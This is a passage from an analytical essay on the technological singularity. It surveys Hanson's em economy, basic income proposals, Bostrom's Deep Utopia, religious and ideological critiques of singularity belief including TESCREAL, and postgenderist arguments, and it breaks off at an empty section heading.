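Hayles traces the belief that a mind can do without its body to the 1940s, when Claude Shannon defined information by the probability of a message. His definition ignores what the message means and what carries it, so it works equally well for telegraphs and radio. At a series of conferences on cybernetics, scientists began applying this idea to living things. The British researcher Donald MacKay proposed measuring information by the change it makes in whoever receives it, but that was much harder to calculate, and Shannon's version prevailed. In her account, people then forgot that engineers had left out the body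 for convenience, and mistook the omission for a discovery about minds. She insists that information always exists in some physical medium, and that human thought depends on the particular body in which it developed. She also examines who was in a position to ignore their bodies, which leads to arguments about gender.

Proponents can accept much of this. An emulation would run on physical hardware, and most proponents expect it to need a body, real or simulated. The fly experiment supports Hayles on the importance of the body. When Minnick and colleagues recorded the commands to the fly's legs and replayed them from a slightly rotated start, with the senses cut off, the fly reached 2 percent of the sources, compared with 94 percent when it could sense where it was going. But the fly's body was software. Hayles's argument is therefore a strong objection to copying a brain by itself, but a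 weaker one to copying a brain and giving it a body. Hormones, the gut and the immune system also affect mood and thought, and nobody knows how much of them an emulation would need.

### Self-improving machines without merged people

Good's intelligence explosion does not require implants or uploads. AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research by late 2026, through ordinary software on ordinary chips. Brain emulation could also start an explosion, since emulated researchers could be copied in large numbers and run fast. Robin Hanson has worked out an economy of such workers, whom he calls ems. But AI is far ahead of emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers the hope that emulated people could supply trusted human thinking while others build superintelligence, which would help only if emulation arrived in time.

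Machines might supply the missing neuroscience afterwards. AI has already made tracing neurons much cheaper, and a superintelligence might learn to infer a synapse's strength from its appearance. It would still have to wait for some experiments on living tissue, and someone would have to want the work done. A company that could run a machine scientist at computer speed would gain little by routing the machine's thoughts through a brain that works at ten bits per second. Kurzweil says that AI will extend us rather than compete with us, but he predicts human-level AI in 2029 and a connection between brains and the cloud in the 2030s. If he is right about the dates, very capable machines will exist for some years before merged humans do, and what happens to people in those years will depend on who controls the machines and what the machines' goals are.

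People might also refuse to merge with machines. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2021 about chips that would let healthy people process information much faster, 56 percent thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society and 13 percent a good one.

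## The economy and society after the singularity

The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed description of a post-human society in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that engineers can cheaply copy human brains into computers, and uses standard economics, physics and psychology to work out how the copies, or ems, would live. Kurzweil expects falling prices and a basic income to make everyone comfortable, and Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if machines did everything better. All three have to explain how people would live once nobody needs to pay them to work.

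### A third jump in growth

Hanson argues that economic history is a series of long eras of steady exponential growth separated by sudden jumps in the growth rate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Dividing 15 years by the size of each earlier jump gives two guesses at the doubling time in the next era.

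| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | – | 0.0003 percent |
| Farming | 900 years | 278 times | 0.08 percent |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times | 4.7 percent |
| Next, with a jump like industry's | 3 months | 60 times | 16-fold |
| Next, with a jump like farming's | 20 days | 278 times | about 375,000-fold |

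The article itself gives a faster range, "a week to a month". That is closer to Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. His preferred model puts the true doubling time of industry at 6.3 years and that of the next growth mode at about two weeks. In this model, the 6.3-year growth becomes dominant around 2020. But world output has grown by only 3 to 4 percent a year since 2000, which doubles it in about twenty years, so the slower figures in the table are easier to defend.

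Two jumps are also very little evidence, and the first depends on rough estimates of prehistoric population. Hanson checked his models by fitting them to pre-1900 data. A simpler model predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred one predicted only 22-fold. If each era lasts a similar number of doublings, the preferred model dates the next jump to 1976 or 1996. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century. *A note on historical economic growth* adds that the same record could show continuous acceleration, in which case there is no typical jump to project forward.

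In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson also proposes a mechanism for the next jump in economic growth. Factories can double their own capital in weeks or months, but extra machines are of little use without workers, who take decades to raise and train. If factories could make workers too, the whole economy could grow at the factories' pace. Machines as capable as people would be enough, without an intelligence explosion. Hanson doubts that such an explosion will cause the next jump, because thousands of feedback loops are possible and only about five have ever transformed growth.

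FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that models of this kind depend on an exact assumption, that doubling capital, including machine workers, doubles output. If output rises even slightly less, growth eventually slows, and how soon depends on the size of the shortfall. If output rises with the 0.9 power of capital, the growth rate halves only after capital has doubled ten times, to about a thousand times its original level. If the power is 0.5, because land, energy or ores run short, the rate halves after two doublings. The objection rules out endless explosive growth, but one enormous expansion could still happen before growth slows.

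### Workers who can be copied

Suppose the hardware for an em costs $1 an hour to rent and its work earns $10. Anyone allowed to copy the em can profit by making another, and competition between the copies pushes the wage down towards $1. Hanson expects almost all wages to end up within about four times the hardware's cost once companies have scanned a thousand competing workers. He calls such wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth keeps most people near subsistence. Ems would not go hungry or fall ill, and they would relax in beautiful virtual worlds, but they might work twelve hours a day.

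An employer could train one em and copy it a million times, so most ems would descend from the thousand or so most productive people. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects each clan to raise money and negotiate wages as a group. Much of the work would go to "spurs", copies that start in the morning and end or retire by evening. He thinks ems would see the end of a spur as forgetting part of a day. That depends on their view of personal identity, though employers would presumably copy those who didn't mind.

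The cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, and Hanson expects most to run about a thousand times as fast as a person. To such an em, an economic doubling time of three weeks would feel like 57 years. Growth that looks explosive to humans would therefore seem slower to ems than our own economy's growth seems to us. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says the whole era might last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years.

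Speed also determines where ems live. A person reacts in roughly a tenth of a second, so an em running a thousand times faster reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so two such ems can talk without a noticeable delay only if they are within about 15 kilometres of each other. Hanson therefore expects a few extremely dense cities, with cooling pipes taking up about half of their volume. He expects em speeds to cluster at levels, each about eight times faster than the one below. Faster ems would have higher status, and ems of different speeds might live in different districts.

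Ordinary people would live outside these cities and could not earn a living there. Hanson expects them to be rich as a group, because they would own land, buildings and shares in an economy that doubles every few weeks. He compares them to today's pensioners, whom workers rarely rob or kill, and advises readers to own assets that do not depend on wages. People with no assets would need help from others. According to the *World Inequality Report*, the poorest half of the world's adults owned about 2 percent of its wealth in 2021.

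The weakest part of Hanson's scenario is its starting point. He assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when brain emulations, or ems, arrived, but AI is now far ahead of brain emulation. His argument about wages still applies to any worker that companies can copy cheaply, including an AI agent. But his predictions that ems would be married, religious and good at getting up early depend on ems being scanned from human brains, since he drew those predictions from studies of productive people. He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Governments could keep wages up by limiting copying, though he points out that this would take worldwide enforcement and extensive surveillance.

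### Abundance and a basic income

Kurzweil said at the TED conference in 2018 that rich countries would have a universal basic income by the early 2030s, and most of the world by the end of that decade. A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. He expects people to live very well on it because he thinks 3D printing, robots and indoor farming will make clothes, houses and food fall in price the way computing has.

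Martin Ford (2009), in *Why I think Robin Hanson is wrong*, pointed out that many low-paid workers would still struggle if everything at Walmart were free, because of their housing and health care costs. Printing a house more cheaply does not create more land where people want to live. Kurzweil's argument works best for things that factories can make in any quantity.

A basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US output. If AI quadrupled output, the same payments would then take less than 3 percent of it. A very productive economy could easily afford this, but voters would still have to get the owners of the machines to pay. Ems would create another problem, because someone who made a million copies of himself could claim a million payments. Hanson expects "one em, one vote" to work badly, presumably for a similar reason.

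Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 on an experiment that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked about 1.3 hours less a week than a group that received $50 a month, and they spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. Most of them kept working, so the experiment provides little evidence about a society in which nobody has a job.

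### What people would do all day

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would still be worth doing if people had built superintelligence safely and governed it well. He does not predict that this will happen. He distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work, but people still have reasons to exercise, shop and bring up children. In "deep redundancy", a drug keeps you as fit as exercise would, a machine chooses your furniture better than you could, and a robot may even be better at looking after your child.

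Bostrom thinks a life like this could still be very good. Technology could make people happier and their experiences richer, and they could do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole by hand. Some purposes also depend on relationships and traditions. For example, a robot can't go to a friend's wedding in your place if she wants you in particular to come.

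Chess gives some support to the idea of artificial goals, since Chess.com had more than 100 million members by the end of 2022, long after computers had overtaken the best human players. Parenting is a harder case, because parents usually want to be good for their children as well as present, and a game cannot replace that. The reply about relationships is stronger here, since a child may want its own parent even when a robot is more skilful.

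Hanson's ems have no such leisure because competition uses up the gains. Bostrom accepts that average income can stay high in the long run only if the population grows more slowly than the economy, which would require coordination. Whether a rich future looks more like Bostrom's or Hanson's therefore depends largely on whether anyone can limit the number of new minds.

### Can anyone describe such a future?

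Vinge wrote of an "opaque wall across the future" at the singularity. If he was right, a book about wages and city plans in the next era seems contradictory. In 1998 Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did, according to his introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can and already understand a good deal about minds unlike their own. Hal Finney added that even insects predict part of what people do. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it correctly treats a person as a large animal to avoid. In his reply, which Finney and colleagues preserve, Vinge said the post-human environment was "not at all specified or restricted", and that he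 liked to speculate about it himself. This reply gave up the strongest form of his claim. Hanson complained that what remained was little more than a prediction of big changes once superhuman minds exist.

*The Age of Em* also avoids most of the contradiction because its minds are human ones running fast, and Vinge's strongest claims were about minds of a different kind. When asked what would follow the em era, Hanson said "I know not what". However, fast ems would have a thousand years or more of their own time to invent something cleverer, and Hanson has to assume that they would not succeed early on. Kurzweil's basic income likewise comes before the singularity, which he dates to 2045. Bostrom does write about life after the singularity, but he discusses what would be valuable then and predicts little about what its inhabitants would do.

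Hanson's other answer is that past forecasters dimly foresaw the social effects of disruptive technologies. This record supports broad conclusions better than detailed ones. If a scenario contains thirty independent claims, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 4 percent. Hanson's wage argument needs only a few assumptions, so it is much more credible than his account of how ems would swear or sing.

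### Who would buy what the machines make?

Ford, a software entrepreneur, thinks mass unemployment could come well before any singularity and prevent it. In his book *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), he argues that workers are also customers, and that companies have no reason to make things if few people can afford them. A singularity might therefore bring rapid economic decline. The decline could start while most people still had jobs, because those who expected to lose theirs for good would spend less. Companies would then lose sales and automate more, and people would save any money the government gave them. Ford thinks that only a guaranteed income would stop this, and that a government would find it very hard to introduce one during a slump.

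Hanson replied that the income workers lose goes to the owners of capital, and that companies can make what the rich want. Ford answered that Hanson was addressing how production is divided, while the danger was that production itself would collapse. He imagined unemployment rising past 15 and then 20 percent, and homeowners who expected never to work again deciding to stop paying their mortgages.

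In a comment on an online forum, Ford argued that machines' use of resources cannot replace consumers. The steel that General Motors buys, for example, counts towards national output only when somebody buys the car. But economists count a new factory or data centre as output when it is built, so owners who kept reinvesting could keep production growing for a long time with few ordinary customers. Ford's argument is stronger when frightened owners stop investing, as they do in a financial crisis. It makes a severe slump plausible on the way to an automated economy, and a slump could delay AI by cutting off its funding. It does not show that an automated economy could never grow.

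### Capitalism after everything else has changed

Ford and Hanson disagree about how a market economy would adjust, but both assume it would continue. James Steinhoff and Atle Mikkola Kjøsen question this assumption in their introduction to a special issue of the Marxist journal New Proposals (2021). They observe that Kurzweil expects the singularity to transform every part of life, and even death, but still expects people to need "business models".

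The Extropians of the 1990s were libertarians, and Kurzweil brought similar ideas to a wide public. But earlier thinkers who wanted to remake human beings included socialists such as the Russian physician Alexander Bogdanov and the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, and Marx hoped technology under common ownership would free everyone from necessity. Steinhoff and Kjøsen conclude that Marxism and transhumanism need not conflict, and that Marxists should try to separate the technology from the pursuit of profit. Jeff Noonan argues in the same issue that the two cannot be combined, because transhumanists want to overcome the limits of organic life and Marxists want to end class oppression. These aims differ, but a society could pursue both.

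The criticism is strong against Kurzweil, who gives little reason why companies would survive when so much else does not. It is weaker against Hanson, who states his assumption about markets and works out its consequences. Yet his ems closely fit Marx's description of the worker, since they must sell their labour to pay for the hardware that keeps them running. Hanson thinks most of them would be glad to exist, but he also wrote in IEEE Spectrum that if docile minds proved the most productive, the em world might consist mainly of trillions of copies of a few very docile people. If employers choose which minds to copy partly for their willingness to work, the workers' contentment is poor evidence that the system treats them well.

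Hanson's rich humans would also depend on ems continuing to respect their property. Ems would have some reason to, because they would retire too and live on savings. AI agents that never retire would lack that reason, so the comparison with pensioners is less reassuring if AI replaces workers before ems do.

### Access to enhancement

Transhumanists disagree about who should get the new abilities. In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Thomas (2024) describes a libertarian wing that stresses each person's right to alter their own body, and a "technoprogressive" wing, represented by the sociologist James Hughes, that wants everyone to benefit. Thomas doubts that everyone will benefit under present-day capitalism, and thinks transhumanists pay too little attention to the economy in which companies develop these technologies.

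Kurzweil usually argues that only the rich can afford a technology while it works badly, and that it is cheap by the time it works well. That was true of mobile phones, but it has often not been true of medicine. Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease that US regulators approved in 2023, has a list price of $2.2 million.

A delay in getting new technology matters more when progress is fast, even if everyone eventually gets it. If abilities double every fifteen years, people who get each advance five years late are about 20 percent behind. If abilities double every year, the same delay leaves them with 1/32 of the first users' abilities. Early users could also use their gains to develop the next improvement. And if most applicants for a job had an implant that made them better at it, people who exercised their right to refuse one would be less likely to be hired.

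Jaron Lanier objects to describing these changes as something technology does to people. People decide what to build and who owns it, and he thinks talk of autonomous machines hides those decisions and the human work the machines depend on. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he gives the example of translation programs, which learn from human translations without the translators being paid. He wants companies to pay everyone whose data they use. He prefers this to a basic income, which he thinks would leave people dependent on whoever hands it out.

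Payments for data would give people some bargaining power, but probably not a living income. If OpenAI and Anthropic divided all their revenue, about $100 billion a year at the July 2026 rate, among a billion contributors, each contributor would get about $100 a year. The sum could grow with the industry, but people's bargaining power would shrink if machines learned more from their own experiments and less from what people write.

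## The singularity as religion or ideology

Some critics ask why people believe in the singularity and leave open whether it will happen. Several compare the belief to the religious hope of a new world and eternal life. Others think it serves an economic order, a political tradition or companies with products to sell. *About the "Singularity"* (2013), in the literary magazine *Kenyon Review*, treated the singularity as a kind of science fiction, valuable for what we can learn from it about the people who admire it. On this view, to ask whether Kurzweil is right is "to mistake the nature of prophecy". But Kurzweil has given dates and bet money on one of them, so he expects people to ask whether he is right.

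### Apocalyptic AI

The best-known religious reading of the singularity is by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the world as it was, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation that people would receive purified bodies to live in it. He found the same elements in Moravec and Kurzweil. For them, our slow, forgetful, short-lived bodies are the source of alienation, cyberspace is the new world, and uploading provides the new body. In Kurzweil's books the law of accelerating returns settles the outcome in advance, as God does in the ancient texts.

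Kurzweil is open about the resemblance. Fisher and Severini note that when a documentary asked him whether God exists, he answered "Not yet".

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) went further and argued that these beliefs result from the influence of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought on Western culture. He compared the West with Japan, where, in Shinto tradition, manufactured objects can hold sacred power as natural ones do, and priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots. This suggests that religion affects how people receive robots, but two cultures are a small sample. The wish to live forever also need not come from Christianity, since China's first emperor sent expeditions to find an elixir of immortality two centuries before Christ. The belief that history is heading toward a single transforming event is more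 distinctively biblical.

In *Black Mass* (2007), the philosopher John Gray argued that modern revolutionary movements took over the Christian myth of an end to history and replaced God with human action. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), he placed Kurzweil in a line of people who hoped science would defeat death. One of them was the Soviet official Leonid Krasin, who believed science would one day resurrect the dead and helped to preserve Lenin's body.

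Religious thinkers disagree about how closely the singularity resembles religion. According to Geraci and Robinson, the theologian Noreen Herzfeld found posthumanists' hopes at odds with most of what Christianity promises. The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon argued in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011) that the singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with religious views.

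### Which parallels fit Kurzweil, Good and Vinge

In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Eden, Moor and colleagues distinguish a scenario in which software becomes superintelligent from one in which people enhance themselves until they overcome ageing, disease and death. Most of the religious parallels concern the second scenario, so they fit some writers much better than others.

| Parallel | Kurzweil | Good (1965) | Vinge (1993) |
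|---|---|---|---|
| The present age will soon end | Yes, in 2045 | Yes, probably by 2000 | Yes, between 2005 and 2030 |
| The outcome is certain | Yes, by his law | No, only "more probable than not" | Only if it is possible at all |
| People will be saved | Yes, though he sees dangers | Only if the machine is docile | Perhaps, but they may die out |
| People will escape their bodies | Yes | No | Possibly |
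| An elect understands what is coming | Yes, the "singularitarians" | No | No, since nobody can see past the horizon |

The comparison of singularitarians to a religious elect is fairly loose even in Kurzweil's case, since anyone can read his books and become a singularitarian in his sense. Geraci reports that Singularity University accepted only 40 of more than 1,200 applicants to its first graduate programme, but ordinary business schools also reject most applicants.

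Of the parallels with religion, only the first, the expectation of a great change soon, applies fully to Good and Vinge as well as Kurzweil. Expecting such a change is not religious in itself, since epidemiologists who warned of a pandemic before 2020 also expected one.

Religious patterns also appear among people who reject Kurzweil's mysticism. In 2010 Roko, a member of the forum LessWrong, imagined a future superintelligence that punishes anyone who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Readers named the idea "Roko's basilisk". *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler, 2018) compares it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The essay finds a tension between the forum's open contempt for religion and its return to religious stories. However, the basilisk became famous mainly as an oddity, so it is a poor guide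 to what singularitarians in general believe.

### Belief without evidence

In a chapter of Eden and colleagues' collection, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello criticise Good's version. They compare the intelligence explosion to a Christian miracle, because both are momentous, unseen and distant in time. People could justify believing in such an event by deducing it from premises that nobody can doubt, or by collecting enough evidence. The three find neither such a proof nor enough evidence, and conclude that believers are "fideists", who rest their belief on faith, but not that the explosion won't happen.

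Vinge replied that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for future technology have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He also welcomed a milestone his critics had proposed, a machine that can write a program from a description of a simple function in ordinary mathematical notation. AI has since passed that milestone by a wide margin, and METR has found that AI probably speeds up research at Anthropic. Believers in Good's feedback loop therefore have evidence that they lacked in 2012, though it falls well short of making an intelligence explosion certain.

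Diane Proudfoot's chapter in the same collection discusses immortality through software, which she calls "techno-supernaturalism". Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler expect future machines to resurrect everyone who has ever lived by simulating them. Proudfoot objects that the traces the dead leave behind would fit many different pasts, so the machines could not tell which one to simulate. She adds that nobody can know whether they would want to. Tipler suggests that the machines would feel obliged to honour their human "parents", but Proudfoot thinks guessing at the wishes of superhuman minds is as much a matter of faith as guessing at God's.

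Proudfoot also finds faith in Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern of information. Kurzweil concedes that a copy of him made during his lifetime, with the same pattern, would not be him. Proudfoot thinks this refutes his theory, yet he keeps it "despite these dilemmas". She quotes Voltaire's remark that faith means believing what our understanding tells us is false. Her criticism is a little harsh, because every theory of personal identity has trouble with some cases, and philosophers often keep a theory while they try to solve them. But Kurzweil offers uploading as a way to survive death, and someone deciding whether to have their brain destroyed would need a better answer to whether the upload would be them.

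### Whose future it is

Critics who call the singularity an ideology ask whose interests the belief serves. In *Teleportation, Cyborgs and the Posthuman Ideology*, Mervyn Bendle (2002) used the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser's definition of ideology as a picture of the world that leads people to misunderstand the real conditions of their lives. Bendle argued that posthumanists teach people to see themselves as information that could exist in a computer, and to overlook their place in an exploitative economy.

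As evidence, he said that posthumanists present unlikely claims as common knowledge, so that anyone who doubts them seems ignorant, and that they say "we" will live forever when they mean a rich minority. He contrasted this minority with the millions of people in Africa dying of AIDS without affordable treatment. By the end of 2024, more than 30 million people worldwide were receiving HIV drugs, so technology did reach many of the people he had in mind, but only after campaigners, governments and makers of generic drugs had forced prices down. This supports his point that technology alone does not determine who benefits.

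Like the Marxist critics of Kurzweil's economics, Phillip Stephens objected in *The Technological Singularity* (2015) that business models survive Kurzweil's singularity. He took this as a sign that Kurzweil had projected present-day capitalism onto the future. But Stephens also noticed that the story resembles classical Marxism, in which history moves towards a final stage of plenty. If the same story can serve both capitalists and Marxists, we can't tell whose interests it serves from its structure alone.

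Stephens also complained that Kurzweil calls progress inevitable without knowing what will replace today's chips. This is only partly fair, since Kurzweil did name a successor and computing has already kept improving through one change of approach, though that does not guarantee it will do so again.

### TESCREAL and its critics

In 2024 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's team on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on what they call the "TESCREAL bundle". The letters stand for seven overlapping movements:

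- transhumanism
- Extropianism
- singularitarianism
- cosmism, which hopes to spread intelligence through space
- rationalism, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres argue that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI. In their view, companies talk about benefiting humanity while harming marginalised people and concentrating power.

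Eli Sennesh and the transhumanist James Hughes replied in 2023, when the acronym was circulating but before the paper appeared. They compared the idea to a conspiracy theory, and complained that it ignored transhumanism's left-wing tradition and grouped together philosophies that contradict one another. Ozy Brennan argued in 2024 in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, that Gebru and Torres had treated the movements as a single bloc and taken thought experiments out of context.

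Critics of the TESCREAL label are right that it covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, while others under the label want it as soon as possible. Gebru and Torres can answer that both sides assume AGI would be enormously powerful and would decide humanity's future. But people who share that assumption can still have different politics.

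Transhumanism does have a link with eugenics, although most transhumanists reject the compulsion that earlier eugenicists used. In the United States alone, states sterilised more than 60,000 people. Leaving the choice to parents removes the compulsion, but someone still has to judge which traits are worth having, and old prejudices can influence that judgement. Bendle describes an earlier dispute of this kind, which began in Germany in 1999 when the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk suggested that genetic engineering might take over education's task of improving people. Good's argument has no link with eugenics because it concerns machines that design machines.

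Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on their historical claims about eugenics. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a definite task, such as translation, but nobody can test AGI properly because nobody has specified what it should do. They would prefer companies to build well-defined systems.

### Selling the singularity

Several of the people who announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun run AI companies. Critics suspect that such language is advertising, because a product that might transform the world seems worth more to investors than a useful but unreliable program. Talk of danger can have the same effect. Religion News Service quotes Adam Becker's argument that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity serve the same interests as those who expect it to solve every problem. Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI and would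 gain from lighter regulation, says some company heads exaggerate the dangers to get regulations that would keep out new competitors.

Some people who talk this way are sincere. Fisher and Severini cite Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who told the US Congress in 2024 that outsiders often dismiss AGI as a "marketing ploy" while engineers at the big companies pursue it in earnest. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in AI, left Google in 2023 over his fears about the technology. Sincere people can still be wrong, and companies can profit from what they say.

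### What the origin of a belief can show

A critic who rejects a belief because of its origin commits the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like the Book of Genesis. Most accepted a later version after 1965, when radio astronomers reported radiation left over from a hot early universe, evidence that did not depend on Lemaître's religion.

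In *Transhumanism*, Sherbert (2024) calls the transhumanist movement a survival of Christian ideology in secular form. Even if that is correct, whether computers will match human thought doesn't depend on Christianity. Proudfoot suggests that people may believe in software immortality because it relieves their fear of death, but she acknowledges that this doesn't make the singularity hypothesis false. Geraci also leaves aside whether the predictions are accurate.

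The origin of a belief matters when the believer's word is the main evidence for it, because a stake in the answer weakens his testimony, though it doesn't make it false. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that an intelligence explosion has begun, and the head of an AI company says that it has. If he would say so 90 percent of the time when it was true and 60 percent of the time when it was false, his statement should raise your estimate only to about 14 percent. If a more careful observer would say so just as often when it was true but only 9 percent of the time when it was false, the same statement from that observer should raise your estimate to about 53 percent.

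Critics can also object that someone holds a belief in a way that no evidence could change. This is partly true of Kurzweil. He has kept his date of 2045 even though computing has fallen behind the schedule he used to calculate it, and no experiment could test his belief that an upload would be the same person. But the objection does not apply to his 2029 prediction, because he agreed on a test with a sceptic and left the verdict to judges.

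The strength of the marketing charge depends on the evidence a company offers. The charge gives no reason to doubt a mathematical proof that anyone can check on a computer. It gives some reason to doubt METR's findings at Anthropic, because the company removed much of the evidence before publication. It gives the most reason to doubt Sam Altman's statement that we are now in the singularity, which fits poorly with his forecast from the month before.

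## The claim that technology will end gender

Some people who expect humans to outgrow their bodies also expect them to outgrow gender. Postgenderism is the view that technology will and should make sex and gender traits a matter of choice. Sex here means the bodily difference between male and female, and gender means the roles, expectations and sense of identity that go with it. Dvorsky and Hughes (2008) make the fullest case for this view in *Postgenderism*. George Dvorsky is a Canadian futurist, and James Hughes the sociologist who speaks for the egalitarian wing of transhumanism.

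### The argument in four steps

1. Men and women differ in their bodies, their brains and their part in reproduction. Social reform can reduce inequality only so far while those differences remain.
2. Technology can change all three.
3. People will then choose which traits to keep, so nobody will have a gender against their will.
4. Beings that eventually leave biology behind will have no gender at all.

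Dvorsky and Hughes accept that machines have made male strength less important at work, and that contraception and abortion have freed women from constant pregnancy. But they think efforts to create a gender-neutral society have "reached the limits of biological gender". Women still lose more at work than men do from having children, and Dvorsky and Hughes believe that some differences in abilities and ambitions are innate.

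They look to artificial wombs for reproduction, and to eggs and sperm made from ordinary body cells, which would let two men, two women or three people have a child together. Gene therapy and tissue engineering would change bodies, and drugs would change brains, for example by treating depression in women and aggression in men. They also expect people to adjust how strongly they bond with a partner, because genes that regulate the hormone vasopressin affect whether male voles stay with one mate.

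Dvorsky (2008) had put the case more bluntly two months before the paper, writing in *Overcoming Gender* that "gender is a disease" and that anyone who denied profound inborn differences between the sexes was hallucinating. Glenn (2008), in *Postgenderism*, a post on a women's bioethics blog, recalls that an early draft of the joint paper drew criticism. Very few of the blog's readers wanted to "overcome" gender, and the authors revised the draft to put more weight on choice.

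### Firestone's artificial womb

The radical feminist Shulamith Firestone had proposed a technological escape from reproduction nearly forty years before. In *The Dialectic of Sex*, Firestone (1970) borrowed Marx's method but argued that the first division of labour was between the sexes. In her account, pregnancy, childbirth and nursing made women depend on men for survival, and human infants stay helpless for a long time. She wanted women to seize control of reproduction, as Marx wanted workers to seize the factories. In the society she proposed, artificial reproduction would at least be an option, small groups would bring up children, and automation would end work altogether.

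According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Ectogenesis as a Theme in The Dialectic of Sex*, Firestone drew on Simone de Beauvoir, who thought society makes females into women. Firestone put more weight on biology, but her goal was still social. She wrote that genital differences "would no longer matter culturally". Dvorsky and Hughes quote this sentence without its last word, which makes her position sound closer to theirs than it was. In Firestone's future, bodies could still differ, as long as nobody's place in society depended on the difference.

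Firestone also warned that removing the biological basis of women's oppression would not guarantee their freedom. Men would have little reason to give up their power and could use new fertility technology to strengthen it. She therefore thought the artificial womb could free women only as part of a revolution.

### Other routes to the same end

Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, argued in *The Apartheid of Sex* (1995) that the law should stop sorting people into male and female. In *From Transgender to Transhuman* (2011), Rothblatt extended the argument to the body itself. If a person's genitals do not determine who the person is, a biological body may not be essential either, and a software mind could have rights. *Posthuman Gender* (Abbott, 2013) draws an important distinction between this position and that of Dvorsky and Hughes. Rothblatt thinks there are as many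 gender identities as people and that society could recognise this now, whereas Dvorsky and Hughes think society must wait for biotechnology to complete the move beyond male and female.

Kurzweil treats a change of body mainly as an enjoyable new freedom. Dani Pettas, on Singularity Weblog, quotes his prediction that in virtual reality "we will be able to change our appearance and effectively become other people". Kurzweil expects that in the 2040s people will also be able to reshape their physical bodies at will. In 2001 he tried a simple version, performing at a conference as a female singer called Ramona. But people can change sex in a game without gender mattering any less. A man who plays a woman online relies on the other players to know what a woman is supposed to look like, and he can go back to being a man afterwards.

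In *Zeros + Ones* (1997), the British writer Sadie Plant argued that men had used both women and machines as tools, and that the two were now escaping together. She began with Ada Lovelace, who wrote about programming a mechanical computer in the 1840s, and traced the computer's punched cards back to weaving. Women later worked the telephone exchanges, the typewriters and the first electronic computers. Plant thought men had built these networks to extend their control and were losing it as the networks grew.

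Plant's history restores many women to the story of computing, but the evidence from the computer industry goes against her prediction. Women earned about 37 percent of American bachelor's degrees in computer science in the mid-1980s and only about 18 percent in the early 2010s, and the share has since recovered only a little. Women gained ground in many other professions over those decades, but it is hard to credit computers with those gains when women lost ground in computing.

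The writer n1x took this line of thought much further in *Gender Acceleration: A Blackpaper* (2018). Plant had worked at Warwick University with the philosopher Nick Land. Triple Ampersand (2025) finds "an imminent gender-abolitionist post-humanity" in Land's early writing. In n1x's version, as capitalism and computing stop serving humans, they also free the feminine from serving men. n1x argues that trans women are at the front of this process because they have given up both masculinity and its part in reproduction. In this account, the process ends with machines that reproduce without sex or humans.

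Unlike Dvorsky and Hughes, n1x does not expect anyone to choose this future. The text is closer to myth than to forecasting and contains almost nothing readers could check. A separate *Gender Accelerationist Manifesto* of 2019, by Storm and Flores, is a political programme. Durham's *Introduction to Gender Acceleration* quotes its aim as "using gender's own process of decay to destroy the gender class system". Xenofeminism, another movement of the 2010s, also aims to use technology to abolish gender. *Appropriating the Alien* quotes one of its founders, Helen Hester, describing it as "technomaterialist, anti-naturalist and gender abolitionist".

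### What doctors and laboratories can do so far

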